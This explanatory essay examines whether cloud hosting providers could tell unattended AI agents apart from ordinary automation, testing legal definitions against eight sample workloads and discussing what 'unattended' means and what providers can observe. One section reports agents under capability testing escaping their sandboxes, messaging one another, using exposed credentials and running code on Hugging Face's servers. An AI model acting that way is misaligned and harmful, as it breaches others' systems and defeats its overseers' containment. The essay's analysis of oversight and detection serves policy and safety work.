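# Telling unattended AI agents apart from ordinary automated cloud workloads

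## What already runs in the cloud with no person present

A hosting provider rents out computers, or parts of them, on which customers run their own software. A customer may rent a whole server, a container (a packaged program that shares a machine with others but has its own files and limits) or a function (a short piece of code that the provider runs whenever something triggers it). A workload is any program or set of programs that a customer runs this way. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba are large hosting providers, and there are many smaller ones.

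An AI agent is, roughly, software that runs a language model in a loop, using tools to turn the model's output into actions and returning the results to the model. A law or contract might give hosting providers a duty that applies only to unattended AI agents, such as keeping a register of them or being able to stop them. Someone would then have to define which workloads the duty covers, and the provider would have to be able to identify them. Both tasks are difficult because clouds have always run software with no person present.

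### Ordinary automation

The simplest case is the cron job, a program that runs at set times. It is named after the Unix scheduler, cron, which keeps a table of times and commands. A line beginning `0 2 * * *` runs its command at two every morning, and a typical command copies a shop's customer database to a storage service. Once an administrator has written the line, the job may run for years without anyone thinking about it.

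Continuous integration (CI) means building and testing software automatically whenever its code changes. When a developer submits a change, the CI system starts a fresh machine within seconds, downloads the code and the libraries it needs, compiles everything, runs the tests, reports the result and deletes the machine. Programmers call this sequence of steps a pipeline. An outside observer sees ten minutes of downloads, new processes and shell commands (the text commands that start programs on a machine), after which activity stops.

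Bots act over a network, usually in response to some event. A search engine's crawler fetches web pages. Dependabot, a bot on the code-hosting site GitHub, checks whether a project relies on outdated libraries and proposes code changes to update them. Like an agent, it examines a situation, picks an action and carries it out on somebody else's project, but it does this routine work by fixed rules, without a language model.

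A batch job processes a set of data and stops when it has finished. A film studio rendering 5,000 frames, for example, may rent two hundred machines at eight in the evening, run their processors at full capacity, and return them all by morning.

All of these programs get their permissions through service accounts, which are logins that belong to programs. The backup job needs to read the database and write to storage, so an administrator creates an account for it and gives the program a secret key. The provider's logs then record that the account "backup-job" wrote a file at 2:03, but not what kind of software held the key. An agent with the same key leaves the same entry, and so does an employee who copies the key and types commands by hand.

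### One turn of an agent loop

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, defines an agent by three features. An agent reaches a language model, either over the network or on the same machine. It runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions. It also has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines fit this definition.

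Take a coding agent whose task is to repair a failing test. One turn of its loop goes like this:

1. The program gathers the current state into one long text: the task, a description of each tool, and a record of the steps so far. It sends the text to a model endpoint, the network address at which a language model answers requests.
2. The model reads the text and generates a reply. Here the reply is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and what to do with it: run the test suite in a certain folder.
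3. The program checks that its settings allow the call and runs the command. The model itself executes nothing.
4. The tests print an error message. The program adds the message to the record and sends the whole text to the model again, which begins the next turn.

The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, or when the program reaches a limit on turns, time or money. A developer can have the program pause before step 3 and wait for a keypress. Without that pause, the same code will run with no one present.

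Most of the heavy computation usually happens on the machines of a model provider, a company that runs a language model and sells access to it over a network. The rented server holds a small program that sends text, waits, and runs commands. Canale and Soulis describe several routes from such a program to a model. The program can call the model provider directly, or go through a cloud platform that resells the model, an aggregator that offers hundreds of models at one address, or a relay with an arbitrary domain name. It can also use a model on the same machine, which creates no outside traffic. Changing the route often takes a single setting.

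An agent differs from a CI pipeline mainly in when its commands are determined. A pipeline's configuration file lists the commands it will run. An agent's model generates each new command after the previous one, so no file lists them in advance. Once a command runs, though, it is an ordinary command. Canale and Soulis note that an agent holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands, as does `npm install`, which programmers use to download JavaScript libraries.

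### What a hosting provider can observe

How much of this a provider could notice depends on how far into the customer's affairs it is willing, and allowed, to look. From the least intrusive source to the most, it has:

1. Billing and account records. The provider knows who pays, which products the customer rents and when each machine started and stopped. It could not send an invoice otherwise.
2. Processor and memory use. The provider's own software divides each physical computer among several customers, and it measures what each one consumes without opening anything of theirs. A rendering job shows up as hours at full load. An agent waiting for a model's reply barely registers, and neither does a web server at four in the morning.
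3. Network metadata: which addresses a machine exchanges traffic with, when, and how much. Encryption hides the contents of that traffic but leaves the addresses visible. If the customer uses the provider's service for looking up internet names, the provider can also log the names.
4. Logs of the provider's own managed services, such as its databases, storage, schedulers and language models. Each request leaves a record of the service account, the operation and the time. A customer who starts a job with the provider's scheduler has in effect told the provider that a clock started it. The same job under cron, inside a rented server, leaves no such record.
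5. The contents of the customer's machine: files, running processes, memory. An agent's instructions and its record of past steps would be here in plain text, though law and contract limit when a provider may look.

Metadata is whatever a provider can see of a workload without reading its data, including billing, timing, addresses, traffic volume, and processor and memory use. It appeals to anyone drafting a duty because providers already collect most of it and collecting it exposes nobody's documents.

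Canale and Soulis list the blind spots of a company that watches its own network for agents. The company sees an encrypted connection, often to a delivery network that unrelated services share, but not which process opened it. It also cannot see a model that runs locally. Canale and Soulis study office computers, but a hosting provider that looks at a customer's server from outside has much the same blind spots. They avoid the problem by installing their detector on each Windows machine with full system privileges. An employer can do that on its own laptops, but a hosting provider that did it on its customers' servers would be reading the fifth item on the list, and many customers would leave.

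### Eight test workloads

Definitions of "unattended AI agent" tend to sound fine until someone applies them to a particular program. These eight serve as the test cases:

1. A nightly database backup. Cron starts it, it copies the data, it stops.
2. A CI pipeline that builds and tests each code change.
3. A system that adds servers according to a machine-learned forecast. It predicts the next hour's traffic from past traffic and rents machines before the visitors arrive. It spends the customer's money on the strength of a learned prediction, and it contains no language model.
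4. A nightly batch job that sends 100,000 documents to a language model for sorting. The model returns a label for each document and the job stores the label. None of the replies changes what the program does next.
5. A support chatbot that answers when a customer writes. There is a person at the keyboard, but that person does not work for the company that runs the chatbot and has no control over it.
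6. A CI job in which a coding agent edits code until the tests pass. A developer's change triggers the job, and then the developer goes to lunch.
7. A personal agent on a rented server that wakes itself every 30 minutes, checks whether its owner has anything for it to do, and acts if so.
8. A coding agent whose developer approves every command.

A duty on unattended agents is presumably meant to cover the coding agent in CI (6) and the personal agent (7), but not the supervised coding agent (8). Nobody wants it to cover the backup. It might or might not cover the chatbot, probably depending largely on whether the chatbot can only talk or can also issue refunds.

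Several of these workloads closely resemble each other. The plain CI pipeline and the CI job with the coding agent have the same trigger, run on the same kind of short-lived machine and call the same compilers. The document-sorting job may well make more requests to a language model in one night than the personal agent makes in a year, so a provider that only counted these requests would flag the wrong one. The supervised coding agent can be the same software as the one in CI, with one setting changed.

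### The Hugging Face incident

All this was a fairly technical matter until July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and each had to break a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. When some got stuck, they exploited security holes in an internal server for software packages, used it to reach the internet and leave one another messages, and looked for the answers elsewhere. They got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on 41 production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew which model was behind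 the attack, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had driven "end to end", with more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and by October Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) called such break-ins "seemingly routine".

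On 9 July one of the agents found an application that a customer of Modal, an AI cloud platform, had put online. The agent took control of the sandbox behind it and used it as a base for later attacks. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that the platform itself was not compromised. The application belonged to the customer, was open to the internet without a login, and was designed to compile and run code that anyone sent to it. Since running strangers' code was this workload's normal business, it is hard to argue that Modal should have spotted the agent. According to the published accounts, the agents' loops ran on OpenAI's side and Modal's machines executed commands that arrived from outside, so even a perfect detector of agents among Modal's customers might have found nothing. Other services were in a similar position. In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI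 (2026) reported that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four outside services, and had used one of them as a relay. The incident is good evidence that agents can do serious damage with no person directing them, but much weaker evidence that a hosting provider could have recognised them.

### Whether any law already singles agents out

The bills that followed in the US Congress mostly do not address hosting providers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow or shut them down on government orders. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and bring in at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI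 cyber incident* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). Warner's draft dates from June, before the incident, and his office's summary, *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), justifies the bill largely on grounds of competition and consumer choice. The Stop Rogue AI Act of September comes closest to addressing the problem of recognition. It would have a federal standards agency write guidance for organisations on finding the agents in their own networks. Sabin adds that AI bills had made little progress in Congress that session.

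No law in force in the United States or China appears to require hosting providers to tell agents from other workloads. The 3 August version of the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted, but that act requires platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

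Two American proposals address cloud companies directly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US providers verify the identity of foreign customers, with particular concern for those who train large AI models. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as not enacted in a copy from March 2025. The Cloud Security Act, a House bill of June 2026 aimed at Chinese access to advanced chips, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Both measures concern who a provider's customers are or what they do with its hardware, not whether a given program is an agent.

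China has gone further in treating agents as a category of their own. Three government bodies issued joint policy guidance on agents in May 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the guidance calls for authorities to "explore" platforms for registering agents, but this does not oblige cloud companies to register them. In November, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a convention that includes verification and trust mechanisms for agents, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reported. The pact is self-regulation, but it may matter in practice because all three companies rent out computing power on a very large scale.

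The European position is the least certain. Forkast, a trade outlet, reported that the EU's AI Office had given no specific guidance on agents by mid-2026. The EU's general rules on AI or cybersecurity may still impose such a duty, so a European provider would want legal advice before assuming they don't.

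## Definitions of an AI agent, tried on ordinary jobs

A duty on unattended agents needs a definition of "agent" before anyone can ask what "unattended" adds to it. This section tries four definitions, each written for a different purpose. Two academics wrote one in 1996 to clarify their field's vocabulary, a congressman wrote one in 2026 for an amendment, the European Union wrote one to regulate AI in general, and two researchers wrote one to specify what a detector should look for.

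### Agents and programs in 1996

The argument over whether agents differ from ordinary programs is older than language models. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) describes a conversation common among researchers at the time, in which somebody mentions working on autonomous agents and a friend replies that agents sound just like computer programs. The paper then reviews ten definitions of an agent, several of which are far too broad. For example, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook counted anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Every program meets that definition if reading input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting.

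Their own definition has four conditions. An autonomous agent:

1. senses an environment that it is part of, and acts on it;
2. goes on doing so over time;
3. pursues its own agenda;
4. acts in ways that affect what it senses later.

Franklin and Graesser test these conditions on a payroll program. It reads the hours people worked and pays them, so it loosely senses and acts. It arguably has an agenda too, since Franklin and Graesser accept goals that a designer built in. But it fails the fourth condition, because paying the staff in March does not normally change the figures it reads in April. It also fails the second, because after each run it "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again.

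A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. All winter, it measures the temperature, switches on the heating, and then measures a temperature that its own heating has changed. Franklin and Graesser accept this result, but they concede that their class of agents is "too large to be useful" until someone adds further conditions.

That concession matters in a data centre, because much of the software that keeps one running works like a thermostat. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, repeatedly compares how many copies of a program are running with how many the customer wants, and starts or stops copies to close the gap. Its next comparison reflects those changes, so it meets the definition. So does a watchdog that restarts a crashed database and then checks whether it came back. Franklin and Graesser's example of a software agent is Sumpy, which lived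 in a Unix file system, compressed and backed up files, and paused when the machine was busy. Sumpy did roughly the same work as the nightly backup, the first of the eight test workloads.

The condition about time is harder to apply than it looks. Franklin and Graesser review a definition from IBM that covers software acting for a user or another program with "some degree of independence". They ask whether it would include a payroll program, and then what would happen if the program "called itself on a certain day of the month", but they don't answer. Scheduled starts like this are ordinary in a cloud, where cron runs programs on set dates.

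After the definition, Franklin and Graesser list optional properties for sorting agents into kinds. An agent may learn, move between machines, or be "flexible", which they explain as having actions that "are not scripted". Their 1996 definition didn't require an agent to be flexible, but flexibility is most of what people mean by "agent" today.

### The June 2026 amendment and the Stop Rogue AI Act

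Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed a legal definition of an AI agent in a June 2026 amendment, a month before the Hugging Face incident. The definition covers software that uses an AI model to perceive, plan or make decisions, and that "autonomously interacts" with other systems on someone's behalf.

The requirement of an AI model excludes the backup and the plain CI pipeline, but little else. American bills often borrow their definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as the Office of Laurel Lee's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) does, and that definition includes systems that make predictions. If courts read "AI model" as broadly, a sales forecast is one. The list of verbs is also broad, because the "or" means that one verb is enough. A program that uses a model only to read scanned invoices satisfies the list because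 it perceives something.

Interacting with other systems describes nearly every program with a network connection. Acting on someone's behalf excludes none of the eight test workloads, since even the backup runs on behalf of the shop that owns the database. The clause sounds more demanding, perhaps because it recalls estate agents and lawyers, who act with a client's permission. The programs most likely to fail it are the ones a regulator would worry about most. When OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, one could argue that they were no longer acting on anybody's behalf, and a definition of "agent" should not give a defendant that argument.

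That leaves "autonomously", which the amendment does not define. The word could mean that no person takes part when the program acts. Nightly backups have been autonomous in that sense since the 1970s. If a court chose this meaning, the word "unattended" in "unattended agent" would be redundant. "Autonomously" could also mean that the program decides what to do next, whether or not somebody is watching. In that case, a coding agent that comes up with its own commands would count as autonomous even if a developer has to approve each one.

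Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. The Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) mentions agents that employees activate, that vendors deploy, or that arrive inside third-party software, but it contains no definition, so it is unclear whether the June wording survived. One supporter quoted in the announcement calls the bill the AI Agent Standardization and Security Act, so the draft may still have been changing late in the process.

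Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a year from enactment to write standards for deploying agents securely, including how to inventory them and check who is behind each one. Sabin reported that the standards would be mandatory for federal agencies and for federal contractors bidding for new deals, but voluntary for everyone else.

Neither account mentions hosting providers as a group. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud services to the government, so as contractors they would have to take the standards seriously, though presumably for agents they deploy themselves. The announcement's wording is awkward here, because organisations are supposed to find every agent "operating on their systems", and a customer's agent physically operates on the hosting provider's systems. If the bill has the same phrase, somebody will eventually ask whether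 Amazon has to look for its customers' agents. That question could stay open for years under voluntary guidance, but probably not under a procurement rule.

Congress could also avoid having to define an AI agent. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act defines a bot as software that retrieves, scans or "otherwise accesses" a website, and lists crawlers, fetchers and AI agents as examples. Because that definition depends on access to a website, it applies no matter what kind of software chose the page. A duty that applies only to agents would still require a definition that separates them from other software.

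### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not define "agent". It regulates the "AI system", which it defines as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may adapt after deployment but does not have to.

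The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set a very low bar for autonomy. A program that waits for a person to type something still qualifies if it then produces an output that no person has spelled out. "Autonomy" in the Act therefore has little to do with whether anyone is present, and a provider would be wrong to use the Act's term to mean "unattended".

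The definition excludes systems mainly by requiring that they infer. The Act leaves out systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which fairly describes a cron table or a CI configuration file. It includes programs that learned from data, such as an e-mail spam filter, which is one of the Commission's examples. It also includes expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that human experts have encoded, but it isn't obvious where a long list of human rules becomes an expert system. The Commission's guidelines exclude systems that merely speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

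Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that the legislature deliberately left "agent" out of the AI Act. It defined AI systems by function so that the law wouldn't need updating whenever developers changed the architecture, and agents meet every element of that definition. The paper lists five marks of an agent: it breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. But Nannini and colleagues think developers should concentrate on a full inventory of what the agent does, which systems and data it touches, and whom it affects, because the legal obligations depend on those. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act, while a coding agent built around much the same loop usually has lighter obligations.

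This argument is convincing for developers but less so for hosting providers. A developer knows whether its program ranks job applicants, but the company that rents out the server usually doesn't, and could often find out only by reading the customer's data. A duty on hosting providers to recognise agents therefore has to depend on how the program works, which is the sort of category the Act was written to avoid.

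Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reply that the missing definition leaves a gap. They surveyed eleven legal and policy frameworks and object that these treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They see the difference as structural. An ordinary use of a language model runs the model once and returns the output, while an agent runs it in a loop with tools. On this view, a very capable model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model in a loop with write access to a database has a great deal, so a law that identifies agents by capability will pick the wrong one.

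They also criticise definitions that set the bar too high. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, uses "agentic AI" only for systems in which one program coordinates several agents. Other definitions include only systems near the top of a scale of autonomy, which leaves out a single model that plans and acts but does not persist after its task. These would exclude the coding agent in CI (6), because its machine disappears at the end of the job.

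Osmond and Jego are right about the loop, but the definition they propose instead doesn't help much. It describes an "autonomous computational system" that perceives, plans and acts "autonomously", so it still relies on the undefined word. It also has the system "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, that would exclude an agent that broke out of its guardrails, as OpenAI's did in July, just when a regulator needed the definition to cover it. Supervision does come in degrees, even if the loop does not. The same coding agent can ask for approval of every command, only risky commands, or none.

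The Commission more or less holds that the Act needs no separate category for agents. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (2026) reported that the EU technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said the Act applies to agents "mainly" because they have elements of general-purpose AI systems. This left some doubt about whether every agent is an AI system. The security company Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act* traces the doubt to the word "outputs", since the Commission had not decided whether an agent's actions count as outputs. Deleting a file is not obviously a prediction, a piece of content, a recommendation or a decision, although choosing to delete it surely is a decision. By 12 May, the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) had reported that the Commission had updated its official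 answers to confirm that agents come under the Act.

Those answers don't help a provider much. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* calls the line between agents and other AI "blurry and still evolving". According to the Commission, people broadly agree at least that an agent processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect it. Apart from requiring that the agent be AI, this is close to the textbook definition that Franklin and Graesser rejected thirty years ago because it covered every program.

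One European rule comes close to singling out agents, but it covers only AI systems that interact with people. Since 2 August 2026, developers of such systems, including the support chatbot, have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission's guidance on this rule gives agents as an example, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, but an agent that communicates only with other machines, such as one that exchanges data with servers overnight, falls outside it.

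### Three conditions for a detector

Canale and Soulis needed a definition they could turn into a search. They set three conditions, which they call "deliberately operational": a language model, a loop that turns its output into actions, and tools. None of the conditions concerns goals, autonomy or acting for somebody else. They also don't cover human involvement, so a system can meet the definition whether or not a developer approves each command. This is an advantage for a duty on unattended agents, because human absence can then be tested separately.

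It is also the only one of the four definitions that names a technology. Lawyers tend to dislike this because, as Nannini and colleagues note, technology changes. The definition would not cover an agent built on a future model that does not work with language. Unlike "perceives", though, "language model" is something an engineer can check for, at least with access to the program.

Canale and Soulis describe an agent's loop as one that feeds results back to the model, but their three conditions don't require this. The omission makes no difference for most software, but it does for one of the test workloads.

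### The four definitions on the eight workloads

The table shows whether each workload falls under each definition. The EU column is about "AI system", since the Act has no narrower term.

| Workload | Franklin and Graesser | June 2026 amendment | EU AI Act | Canale and Soulis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nightly backup | No | No | No | No |
| 2. CI pipeline | Disputed | No | No | No |
| 3. Scaling by forecast | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
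| 4. Document sorting | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| 5. Support chatbot | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| 6. Coding agent in CI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Personal agent | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Supervised coding agent | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

All four definitions exclude the backup and include the coding agent in CI. They disagree about nearly everything in between.

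**The forecasting system (3)** meets the 1996 definition in the same way as a thermostat. It decides how many machines to add based on how many are already running, and that number reflects its last decision. It fits the amendment even better, because it uses a learned model to make a decision and then deals with the provider's rental system on the customer's behalf, with no person involved. The amendment's wording makes it a clearer case of an agent than a coding agent whose developer approves every command, which can't be what anyone intended.

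Under the EU Act, whether the system qualifies may depend on its forecasting method. It probably qualifies if it uses a neural network, but if it uses linear regression it may fall under the Commission's exclusion, even if it rents the same machines at the same times.

Canale and Soulis's conditions exclude the forecasting system because it contains no language model. The system can spend money unsupervised, which might worry some people, but it uses its forecast only to set how many machines to run. An engineer can list in advance everything it might do, such as running anywhere from two to two hundred machines, and can put a limit on it. Nobody can write such a list for a language model with a command line. A duty meant for software whose actions are hard to foresee need not cover the forecasting system.

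**The document-sorting job (4)** is the hardest to classify under the amendment, which does not define "autonomously". The job runs overnight, unattended, using a model to choose a label for each document and then writing the label to a database. It is an agent if "autonomously" means that no person takes part, but not if it means that the program chooses its own next step, because after every model reply the job stores the label and takes the next document.

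Canale and Soulis presumably didn't mean to include this job either, but a literal reader could. The job reaches a language model and runs a loop 100,000 times. It turns each reply into an action, a database write, and has the database access to do so. But it doesn't return the results to the model, so the label on document 500 has no effect on what the model receives with document 501. Putting the feedback into the conditions themselves would remove the dispute. A statute would need this, because a company with a large sorting job could otherwise argue at length about what "loop" means.

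**The support chatbot (5)** is an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition. Its answers affect what the customer writes next, which gives it the feedback they require. They also count a similar program, Julia, which chatted with players of online text games, as a software agent. The EU Act clearly covers the chatbot too.

Under both the amendment and Canale and Soulis's conditions, whether a chatbot counts as an agent depends on what it can do. A chatbot that can only talk has no tools and interacts with a person rather than another system. One that can look up an order or issue a refund uses a tool to interact with another system. The customer-service agents that Nannini and colleagues describe search a knowledge base, retrieve order histories and process refunds, so a commercial chatbot may well already count as an agent.

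A drafter could narrow the definition by counting only tools that change something, which would exclude a chatbot that just looks up delivery dates. But a tool meant for reading, such as one that fetches any web page, can also send data out by including it in the address it requests. For a duty meant to prevent harm, exempting particular read-only tools would be safer than exempting all tools that read.

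The other disputed cells are less important, but two of them show that "over time" is a poor test. The plain CI pipeline (2) compiles the code, reads the compiler's result and stops if there was an error, so within one run it does respond to what it has done. One could exclude it because it runs for only ten minutes, but the coding agent in CI (6) may not run much longer. The personal agent (7) wakes every 30 minutes, often finds nothing to do, and goes back to sleep, much as the payroll program does between pay days. A strict reading of the 1996 definition would therefore exclude it, although it is the agent that a duty on unattended agents is most obviously for.

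The supervised coding agent (8) is disputed only under the amendment, again because of the word "autonomously". Franklin and Graesser would count it as an agent. They remark that a person in jail is still autonomous despite having lost some freedom of movement, and a developer's ability to refuse a command restricts the agent less than jail restricts a person.

### The clause that separates

The plain CI pipeline and the coding agent in CI make the best comparison because they have the same trigger, use the same compilers and run on the same kind of machine. Both also interact with other systems on the developer's behalf, pursue a goal and respond to results. The only relevant difference is that the agent's next command comes from a language model instead of a file.

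The document-sorting job and the personal agent both call a language model at night with nobody there, but only the personal agent does something different depending on the reply. So here too, the clause that separates agents from ordinary automation is that the model's output determines the next action.

"Perceives", "plans", "has goals", "interacts with other systems", "over time" and "on someone's behalf" don't help tell agents from ordinary programs, because ordinary programs satisfy some of these terms and the others draw the line in the wrong place. "Uses an AI model" excludes the backup and the pipeline, but it doesn't distinguish the sorting job from the personal agent. "Autonomously" separates workloads only after someone has decided what it means. It can mean either that the program chooses its next action, which another clause already covers, or that it runs unattended.

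The clause about choosing is too broad without the others. Without "language model", it would arguably include the forecasting system, whose model chooses how many machines to rent. Without a requirement of tools, it would include a chatbot that only talks, if choosing the next sentence counts as an action. Choosing is also a matter of degree. Suppose the owner of the sorting job adds one line that issues a ten-euro refund for any letter the model labels "complaint". The model's output now chooses between two actions, both of which a person wrote in advance.

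It seems odd to call this an agent because of a single line of code, and a definition can avoid doing so by requiring that the result of each action go back to the model before it chooses again. Franklin and Graesser's fourth condition, which disqualified the payroll program, is useful here if it applies to the language model rather than to the whole program. However, a job that pays out money based on a model's output, 100,000 times a night, would then fall outside the duty. A legislator who cares mainly about unsupervised spending might not accept that, and would do better to regulate the spending directly.

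A definition along these lines would cover software in which a language model's output selects actions, tools carry them out, and the results return to the model before it selects the next one. It includes the coding agent in CI, the personal agent, the supervised coding agent and any chatbot that has tools, and excludes the other four workloads. Applying it requires knowing how a program uses a model's replies, which is visible in the program's source code but not in a bill for processor time. The hosting provider can easily see that a workload runs for a long time, communicates with other systems and belongs to a paying customer, but ordinary workloads have these features too.

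## What "unattended" can mean and whether a provider can see it

The word "unattended" is supposed to limit the duty to agents that nobody is supervising. But people can be absent from a run in several ways, and a drafter who writes "unattended" might mean any of these:

1. No person started the run.
2. No person approves individual actions.
3. No person is watching.
4. No person could intervene in time.
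5. No person has given input for a set period.

### The five meanings on the eight workloads

In the table, "yes" means the workload is unattended in that sense. A run lasts from one trigger until the program next stops. Without this limit, every workload would count as started by a person, because someone once wrote the cron table. "In time" means before an action takes effect, and the set period is five minutes.

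| Workload | Nobody started it | Nobody approves actions | Nobody is watching | Nobody could intervene in time | No input for five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nightly backup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. CI pipeline | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Scaling by forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Document sorting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Support chatbot | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
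| 6. Coding agent in CI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Personal agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Supervised coding agent | No | No | No | No | No |

The personal agent matches the nightly backup on all five meanings of "unattended", and the coding agent in CI matches the plain CI pipeline, so no combination of the meanings can distinguish either agent from its ordinary counterpart. The term does exclude the supervised coding agent, and on some readings the chatbot, but a law still needs the definition of "agent" to exclude the backup.

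Some of these answers can change from one run to the next. A person started a CI pipeline only if a person submitted the change that triggered it. When Dependabot, the bot that updates outdated libraries, submits the change, the pipeline runs the same commands, but no person started it.

The customer talking to a customer-service chatbot reads every answer, but doesn't control the program and may be trying to talk it into a refund. If a duty depends on whether a workload is supervised, only the presence of people responsible for the workload should count. By that test, the chatbot is unattended in nearly every sense.

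The columns for approval and intervention match because software usually acts faster than a person can intervene. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used two popular coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and the median tool call took 0.3 seconds. Someone watching the screen can prevent the next command but can rarely stop the current one, so only an approval step gives a person time to stop a particular action. A drafter could instead take "in time" to mean before serious damage, but then the answer depends on how quickly the damage occurs. An engineer with a phone has a fair chance of stopping the forecasting system's unnecessary machines, which cost money by the hour, but nobody can prevent the damage once a database has been deleted.

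The last column depends on the five-minute period. If the period were an hour, both CI workloads would usually change to "no", because they finish sooner.

### What traces people leave with a provider

The start of a run leaves the best evidence, in the provider's logs as well as its scheduler. If somebody signs in to the provider's console (its control website) and starts a machine there, the log records a user. A service account in that record suggests that a program started the machine.

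These records can be misleading, though. A developer's script may use the developer's personal key, so the log attributes what the script does at three in the morning to a named employee. A person who presses "run" on an outside CI company's website may appear in the provider's log only as that company's service account.

Approvals are much harder to see. Suppose the supervised coding agent runs on a developer's laptop and sends its commands to a rented server over SSH, the usual protocol for controlling a remote machine from a terminal. The agent's request for approval and the developer's keypress both stay on the laptop. The server receives only the command, so an approved command looks the same as one that nobody read.

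Or suppose the loop runs on the rented server and asks its owner for permission through a chat app. The server sends a short encrypted message to the chat company and receives a short encrypted reply. A script that posts "backup finished" to the same app makes much the same connection. The provider can't tell whether the reply was "yes" or whether a person sent it.

Approvals are hard to identify from the pause before a command, even in detailed logs. Zhu and colleagues used the agents' own logs, which are far better data for this than a hosting provider would have. For Codex, they subtracted the time a tool spent running from the total time between request and result. The median difference was 0.13 seconds, and for one call in a hundred it was 10 seconds or more. They suspect that approvals explain part of this long tail, but the difference also includes start-up and scheduling delays, which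 they couldn't separate out using the logs.

Model providers can't reliably see approvals either, even though they receive the full text of each request. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' software. Claude labelled 73% as having some human involvement. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The figure may also miss some human involvement, since a customer's staff can review an action later, where Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic also has no reliable way to link separate requests from customers' software into sessions. A hosting provider that sees only encrypted traffic can tell even less about human involvement or sessions.

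A provider can't directly see whether someone is watching an agent. An open SSH session shows only that two computers are still connected. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, 1% of agent sessions stayed open for more than 206 hours, or over eight days, and 92% of all session time was spent waiting for the next human message. An SSH connection can likewise stay open after the user stops paying attention. A closed connection is also weak evidence that nobody is watching, because common terminal programs keep a job running after the user disconnects, and the user may be following it on a dashboard hosted elsewhere.

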